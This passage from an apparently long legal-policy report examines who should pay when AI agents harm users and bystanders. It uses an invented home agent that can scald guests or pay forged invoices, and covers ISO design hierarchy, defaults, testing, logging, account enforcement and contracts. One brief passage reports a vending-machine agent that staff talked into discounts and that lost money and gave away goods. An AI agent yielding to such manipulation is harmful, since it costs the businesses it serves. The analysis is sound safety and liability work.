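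### People who never agreed

The personal-responsibility argument does not apply to the scalded guest, who broke no rule. Epstein criticized modern product liability but approved of the older rule that let innocent bystanders sue manufacturers. It is harder to decide how the owner and the company should share the guest's loss.

The company loses much of its reason to protect guests if only the owner has to pay, and the owner can be careless with other people's safety if only the company does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states more generally that when several parties can each reduce a danger, any party that faces no liability is likely to invest too little in doing so. It adds that the person who approves an agent's last step is often exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

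Jurors may add to that imbalance. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 Americans short accounts of accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping, and asked them to divide the fault. About 36 percent put some of it on the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. Blame moved from the AI to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the cases where participants had first blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted.

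The wide range is a reason for caution. Once the AI is removed, its share of the blame has to go to the remaining parties, and a juror who assigns part of it to a careless user has not necessarily made a mistake. The participants also read short descriptions alone, while real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. Even so, the shift would cost a guest money under several liability. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI.

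### Restrictions, privacy and open models

A company that has to pay for misuse may restrict or monitor all its users. The home agent might refuse to pay any new plumber, or the deployer might send recordings from inside the house to a monitoring team. This objection complicates the case for company liability, which relies partly on the company's ability to see what its users do. A court that praises this ability encourages companies to collect more data.

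The reply is that many safeguards need no surveillance. A limit on water temperature works without anyone knowing who is in the shower, and a company can count how many households use automatic approval without reading their messages. Lawmakers could count the loss of privacy as a drawback of a safer design, so that a company would not be at fault for declining to spy on its customers. The problem is harder when the danger lies in what a user says, as in the ChatGPT cases, because software cannot flag a threat without examining the conversation.

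Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone can run a copy. Ball notes that these developers often cannot monitor how people use their models, and that anyone with a copy can often remove its safeguards cheaply. Making publishers pay for everything that later users do could end open publication, which helps competition and research. The European directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable. This mostly places liability on whoever has control, although the person harmed may go unpaid if a small deployer built the agent and cannot cover the loss.

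Small deployers have reason to worry about insurance. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left some vaccine makers, sports equipment makers and day-care providers unable to afford coverage. Exempting small firms would leave guests to bear the losses. Requiring insurance would protect guests better, but lawmakers would have to define the required safeguards clearly enough for insurers to set a price.

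Ball, a policy researcher at institutions including the Mercatus Center, would go further and let developers volunteer for inspection by private bodies that the government authorizes. Developers that met a higher standard of care would receive protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, similarly offered certified developers a defense in injury and property-damage cases.

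Haykel fears that inspectors competing for clients would become lenient, and that an audit could be out of date within weeks. Giving up claims against developers in return for inspections may still be worthwhile for misuse that a developer could not have prevented. But it would leave the scalded guest worse off, because the guest would lose a claim against the developer and the inspections might have missed the water heater.

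A related argument is that AI brings benefits its makers cannot charge for. An early self-driving car may teach its maker how to prevent later crashes, which helps people who never bought one. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch concludes that full liability could therefore discourage useful work, but concedes that reducing it would shift some of the harm to victims. He proposes instead that society bear part of the cost, for example through subsidies or mandatory insurance. That is fairer than asking victims to subsidize future progress, but the public would have to be willing to pay.

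### What evidence could settle

Researchers could measure much of this. A deployer could introduce the payment delay for a random half of its households and count the forged payments in each group. It could also offer some customers a refund guarantee and see whether they read fewer requests. Insurers' quotes would show whether small firms can afford coverage. Europe's new rules may also allow a rough comparison with the United States over the next few years, although the two markets differ in other ways.

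Even people who agreed on all the data could disagree about whether a user who knowingly broke a rule deserves a refund, how much privacy to give up to prevent one burn, and whether careful customers owe anything to careless ones. A lawmaker who wants companies to pay for owners' scalds has to take a position on these questions. Making companies liable to guests requires much less agreement, because even a critic such as Epstein would let bystanders sue.

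## How developers and deployers can plan for rule-breaking

Companies choose settings and write warnings long before a jury hears about them, and they cannot wait for lawmakers to agree on who should pay for harm. A court will probably ask what the deployer of the home-management agent expected careless owners to do, and what it did about that. The deployer can prepare by assuming that some people will break each of its usage rules.

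### The misuse inventory

Planning starts with a list of every rule in the terms of use, usage policy, help pages, setup guide and on-screen messages. Beside each rule, the deployer's staff write who will break it, why, and how often.

Machine designers already work this way. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2010) tells them in its standard ISO 12100 to begin with a machine's intended use and any misuse that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". They must also consider bystanders, including visitors and children who know very little about the machine's dangers. A list made this way would include the scalded guest, who isn't mentioned in the deployer's rules.

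The standard does not bind the deployer. It covers machines with moving parts and defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, which leaves out the forged invoice. A court could still treat the standard as evidence of how careful designers work.

The right remedy for a breach depends on why it happened. An owner may approve a dangerous water heater setting because they are distracted by a burning dinner, or because they don't know that water at 65 degrees Celsius scalds. Another may turn on automatic approval because the agent's requests are annoying, and a few may want to hurt someone. A better-worded warning mostly helps owners who don't know about scalding. Sending fewer requests helps those who are distracted or annoyed. Only a limit that owners cannot change does much to stop those who want to cause harm.

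Before launch, the deployer has to estimate how often users will break the rules by looking at similar products, such as coding agents, whose users often approve requests without reading them. ISO cautions designers not to infer a low risk from few or minor accidents, though Justice Hecht drew roughly that inference about Goodrich's tires.

### Ranking the breaches

ISO defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. That is not enough to rank the home agent's rules, as the invented figures used earlier show. Among 100,000 households, scalds cost $400,000 a year. If one household in 100 loses $10,000 to a forger, forged invoices cost $10 million a year, 25 times as much.

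The order reverses if the deployer ranks the rules by what it might have to pay. The economic loss rule may defeat the owners' claims, and a liability cap of $240 per owner would limit the 1,000 defrauded owners to $240,000 in total. A company that ranks the rules this way could therefore neglect the larger loss.

Expected cost is also an incomplete guide, because a guest who never saw the rules cannot take precautions against the agent. The deployer should keep separate lists of bodily injuries and financial losses, and mark the people on each who never agreed to anything. Scalds then top the first list and forged invoices top the second, and the deployer has to deal with both.

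### Remove the danger, guard against it, then warn

For each danger, ISO tells designers to first try to remove or reduce it by changing the machine itself, then to add guards and protective devices against whatever danger is left, and last to provide information such as warnings and manuals. An earlier version, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2003), explained that even good guards "may fail or be violated" and that people may not follow instructions. Comment l and the EU's AI Act express a similar preference.

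The surest way to remove the scalding danger is to give the agent no control over the water temperature. It could still choose when to heat the tank, which provides most of the electricity savings, but the owner would have to change the temperature by hand. If the deployer thinks owners would miss having the agent do this, the next best option is a guard, such as a valve that mixes cold water into the hot before it reaches the tap or a maximum temperature in the heater's own controller.

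The approval rule depends entirely on the owner, so it is a user precaution rather than a guard. ISO groups such precautions separately and notes that they work only if users take them.

Machine builders also use interlocking guards, which Hood's saw lacked. A machine with an interlocking guard runs only while the guard is closed. The deployer could copy this by cutting off the agent's control of the heater whenever the owner turns approvals off and restoring it when the owner turns them back on.

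After each change, the designer has to check for new dangers, such as the Legionella that can grow in a cooler tank.

ISO also ranks a designer's priorities, with safety first, followed by the machine's ability to do its job, ease of use, and cost. Hand's formula gives cost as much weight as the expected loss, so a company that follows the standard will sometimes do more than tort law requires. That margin is useful when nobody knows whether the chance of a scald is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 240,000.

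### Default settings

Many owners will never open the settings menu, just as Mallory Harcourt never learned that her Tesla had an optional PIN. Most households will therefore keep the default settings, so those should be the protective ones.

Companies have a commercial reason to leave safeguards off. In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) of the law firm BakerHostetler imagine a lawsuit against a consumer AI application. Its filters, usage limits and prompts to get help are all switched off by default to make sign-up easier, and the company's own measurements show that people use the application less when they can see the safeguards. At trial, the plaintiffs compare what the company sold with what it could have sold and tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way." The case is hypothetical, but Goodrich and Tesla faced this kind of evidence.

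The deployer can reduce the conflict by replacing its single automatic-approval switch with separate switches for different actions. Room-heating changes and payments to known payees could go through automatically, while water-heater changes and payments to new payees would still need approval. Automatic approval could also expire after a month, although the monthly reminder would be another message that the owner might ignore.

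### Warnings at the moment of risk

The owner may have read the setup guide months before its warning matters, so the deployer should show the warning when the agent is about to act. The warning should also name the possible injury, which Tesla's on-screen messages did not do. "This will make your tap water hot enough to burn skin in seconds, and a guest will not know" gives the owner a reason to stop, which "Approve change to water heater?" does not.

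An owner who has turned on automatic approval will not see this warning unless the agent interrupts anyway, and a guest will not see a message sent to the owner's phone. A tap that displays the water temperature would warn the guest, but it might not help a small child. Ulmer and colleagues advise companies to judge warnings by whether they work in practice as well as by whether they meet the formal requirements, and companies can only learn whether a warning works by watching people use the product.

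### Testing with people who ignore the instructions

A company's own employees are poor test subjects, because they know the rules and what the agent is supposed to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran office vending machines. The agent lost money in a first trial, partly because staff talked it into discounts, and did much better months later with improved models and oversight. But users at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices found weaknesses that testing at Anthropic's own offices had not exposed, and the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

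The deployer could recruit 60 ordinary households, connect the agent to a simulated heater so that nobody gets burned, and tell participants only that it is studying how people use the product. After some weeks, when the novelty has worn off, the agent would ask to set a dangerous temperature. Some participants should be people who skip instructions, and a few should try to get around the controls, for example with a script that presses "approve".

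Even if none of the 60 households approves the request, the true rate could still be about 5 percent, or 5,000 of the 100,000 households. The deployer should decide in advance what result would make it change the design, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

### Logs and reports of misuse

After release, the deployer can replace its estimates with counts. For each risky action, it should record the model version and settings, the exact text the owner saw, how long the owner took to answer, and the command the agent sent. A log that contains only the word "approved" cannot show whether the owner could have noticed the danger. The deployer can count quick approvals across all households without reading anyone's messages, and it can delete details it no longer needs after a set period.

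It also needs a way for people without accounts to report harm. The guest is the person most likely to know that the water was dangerous, but could not use a form that requires a login.

### When to act against an account

Companies have published more about deliberate abuse than about carelessness. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which covers violence, describes automated systems that flag conversations and trained staff who review them in context. OpenAI may then close a user's accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the risk further, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

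Human review is necessary because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 10 of the 100,000 owners want to hurt someone, and the deployer's software flags nine of them and one in every 1,000 of the others. About 100 of the 109 or so flagged households will be harmless, so closing every flagged account automatically would be wrong more than nine times out of ten. Holding the water at a safe temperature in all of those houses while someone investigates would harm almost nobody. The deployer should use mild, reversible measures on weak evidence and close accounts only after a review.

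The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows how much can depend on a company's threshold for reporting users. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that when the company closed the shooter's account, it had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led it to call the police. He wrote that OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, because a user may never mention a target, a weapon or a date, and that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after the police released her name.

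The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, notes that a case falling short of a company's own threshold does not prove that the law required nothing. British Columbia is seeking both money and an order that would change how OpenAI handles violent conversations. Paradoxically, 정 writes, a company that looks for danger may owe more than one that never looks. Reporting a user is also risky, since in Korea it can lead to a dispute over whether the danger was urgent enough to justify disclosing private data. 정 concludes that companies should decide beforehand who makes these decisions and by what criteria, and keep a tamper-proof record of their reasons.

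A company that relaxes its criteria should also apply the new ones to accounts it has already reviewed. Otherwise it may fail to act on an old case that it would now consider an emergency.

### Warnings and updates after the sale

Many American states require a seller that learns of a danger after a sale to warn its customers if a reasonable seller would do so, though some impose a narrower duty or none. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 text, a reasonable seller would give the warning if it knows or should know of a substantial risk; it can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk; a warning can reach them in time for them to act on it; and the risk is great enough to justify the cost. Unlike a maker of hammers, which can rarely find its customers, the deployer has an account for every household and can message them all in an afternoon.

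Courts are much less willing to make a seller improve a product it has already sold. They usually do so only if a regulator has ordered a recall, or if the seller has begun one and handled it carelessly. That reluctance makes sense for tires, which someone has to collect and replace, but less for an agent that the deployer already updates every week. The European directive makes manufacturers liable for failing to supply safety updates. A deployer that learns of several scalds should send the warning the same day, then an update that limits the temperature, because the warning will not reach guests.

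### Records as evidence

Good records help a company prove that it made a defensible choice. Ulmer and colleagues advise companies to document the reasons for their safety decisions with a jury in mind. A note explaining that the deployer chose a mixing valve over a cooler tank because of Legionella would help its defense, but if the deployer had rejected the valve because it would reduce sales by 2 percent, a note recording that reason would be among the first things a plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury.

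The outcome of the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge may depend on such documents. Bond reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI's investigators judged the shooter's conversations to be "a credible threat of gun violence against real people". If the company's files contain that assessment, it will be hard to reconcile with O'Leary's letter, but a reasoned decision that the threat was not credible would be OpenAI's best evidence.

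American law protects one kind of record, evidence of improvements made after an accident. The committee that drafted the federal rule, *Rule 407* of the Federal Rules of Evidence (2010), gave two reasons for this protection. The first is that fixing something is not an admission of fault, because, as an English judge put it in 1869, "the world gets wiser as it gets older." The second, more important reason is that companies might hesitate to make repairs that could count against them in court.

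The protection covers only changes made after the injury in question, which matters for a product that changes every week. Suppose one guest is scalded in February, the deployer adds a temperature limit in March, and a second guest is scalded in April in a house that has not received the update. The first guest generally cannot use the March change to prove a defect, but the second guest can.

The same point could hurt OpenAI, because O'Leary wrote sixteen days after the shooting that the company had begun to refine its criteria "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, the federal rule would not bar them as evidence.

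If the company denies that a precaution was feasible, a plaintiff may also use a later improvement to prove that it was. The deployer's lawyers can keep the March limit out of the first guest's trial by conceding that it was feasible, but this gives the guest part of the proof of a safer design. Internal studies written after an accident generally do not count as improvements, according to *"Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of a legal text on the rule. The jury might therefore read the report that recommended the new limit even if it never hears about the limit itself.

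State rules differ. California's exception for strict-liability claims comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974). A passenger was badly hurt when a Scout, a light off-road vehicle, fell 500 feet into a canyon. He blamed its aluminum gear box, which the maker switched to iron three years later. The court let the jury hear about the switch, reasoning that a mass producer would not risk countless further lawsuits just to keep an improvement out of one trial. The dissenting judge answered that carmakers change hundreds of parts every year for reasons unrelated to safety, and that jurors may treat any change as an admission of fault.

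Rule 407 of the Texas Rules of Evidence follows the federal wording but adds that a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser can help prove the defect. A deployer should send a frank warning despite this risk, because silence about a known danger exposes it to a stronger claim if someone else is hurt, and perhaps to punitive damages.

Keeping few records is risky. Courts consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew, and they can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

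### The contract between developer and deployer

A deployer needs to know which rules it must enforce against its customers. OpenAI requires businesses that build on its models to ensure that their users follow its technical documentation. In an earlier version of its commercial terms, Anthropic asked businesses to make "reasonable efforts" to get users to comply, and asked them to cooperate with requests for information. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes how enforcement can work. When OpenAI sees an app's user trying to create or upload abusive material, it tells the company behind the app, which can ban that user. If the company lets a pattern of abuse continue, OpenAI bans the company.

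The home agent's contract should assign duties according to what each side can see. The deployer knows which households have switched off approvals, so it should enforce the household rules. The developer is better placed to notice when people try the same trick on several deployers' agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between the developer, the deployer and the business using the agent, and that disclosure duties alone do not close them. A contract can go further by requiring each side to report serious incidents to the other within a day or two and to preserve its logs.

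Contracts often allocate costs in the developer's favor. *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, archived by ConductAtlas and last updated in May 2026, requires a business customer to pay judgments that outsiders win against Anthropic over use that violates the Usage Policy, including use by the customer's own users. In the earlier example, the developer owed the guest $60,000 and the deployer owed $90,000. With a clause like this, the developer could try to recover its $60,000 from the deployer. The deployer would answer that the owner had broken the deployer's approval rule, not the developer's policy. The two companies should settle in the contract whether the clause covers violations of the deployer's own rules.

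Developers' promises to protect deployers can be narrow. OpenAI protects business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but withdraws that protection if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. The promise also does not cover physical injuries such as burns, so a small deployer needs either a developer's promise to pay for injuries the model causes or its own insurance.

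The contract should also list the safety settings that the deployer may change. If the deployer wants to stop the model from pausing before risky actions, it should have to notify the developer, repeat the safety tests and accept responsibility for the change. Because a model update can undo a control that used to work, the developer should give notice of updates and let the deployer keep the old version until the new one passes the same tests.

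### The plan for the home agent

The finished plan can fit on a page.

| Rule | Likely breach | Who is hurt | Control chosen | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every water-heater change | Owner switches on automatic approval or taps "approve" without reading | Guests, children, the owner | Mixing valve and fixed maximum; no automatic approval for the heater | Each temperature command, settings and version |
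| Approve every payment to a new payee | Owner approves a forged invoice | The owner | One-day hold, daily limit, check of the payee's details | Invoice, text shown, time taken to answer |
| Do not bypass the controls | Owner runs a script that presses "approve" | Anyone in the house | Limits that work without approvals | Implausibly fast approvals |
| Do not use the agent to harm anyone | Owner asks it to burn a visitor | The visitor | Same fixed maximum; human review of flagged requests | Reviewer's decision and reasons |

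The temperature limit appears, directly or indirectly, in three of the four rows. It protects against the distracted owner, the owner with a script and the owner who means harm, so it is a better use of money than a separate warning for each.

Plans like this tend to fail in familiar ways. A company may write a rule and not enforce it, as Tesla did when it logged McGee's strikeouts and let him keep using Autopilot. The log is then evidence that the company knew he was breaking the rule. A product may also offer a setting that defeats a rule, as the home agent's original switch did. The deployer should then remove the setting or limit it to safe actions, because repeating the rule more prominently doesn't resolve the contradiction. Marketing can also undermine a warning, as the name "Autopilot" did. If the deployer's advertisements promise that owners can "set it and forget it", its lawyers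 will have trouble arguing that an owner who left the agent unsupervised broke the rules. The deployer should therefore show the inventory to the people who write its advertisements.

The companies' 2026 documents follow only parts of this procedure. They cover deliberate abuse fairly completely, with detection, review, penalties and appeals. For ordinary carelessness, OpenAI's terms for its personal agents rely on supervision by the user, a kind of precaution that ISO trusts least. But contract terms don't describe everything a company has built, and OpenAI also offers an automatic review of its agents' actions.

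Anthropic's rule for equipment that can injure people is closer to the engineers' order because it requires limits that work independently of the model. The rule exempts harmless household devices, but a water heater that can scald a guest should not qualify. A deployer that built the home agent on a Claude model would therefore need an independent limit on the heater, even if the owners approved every change.
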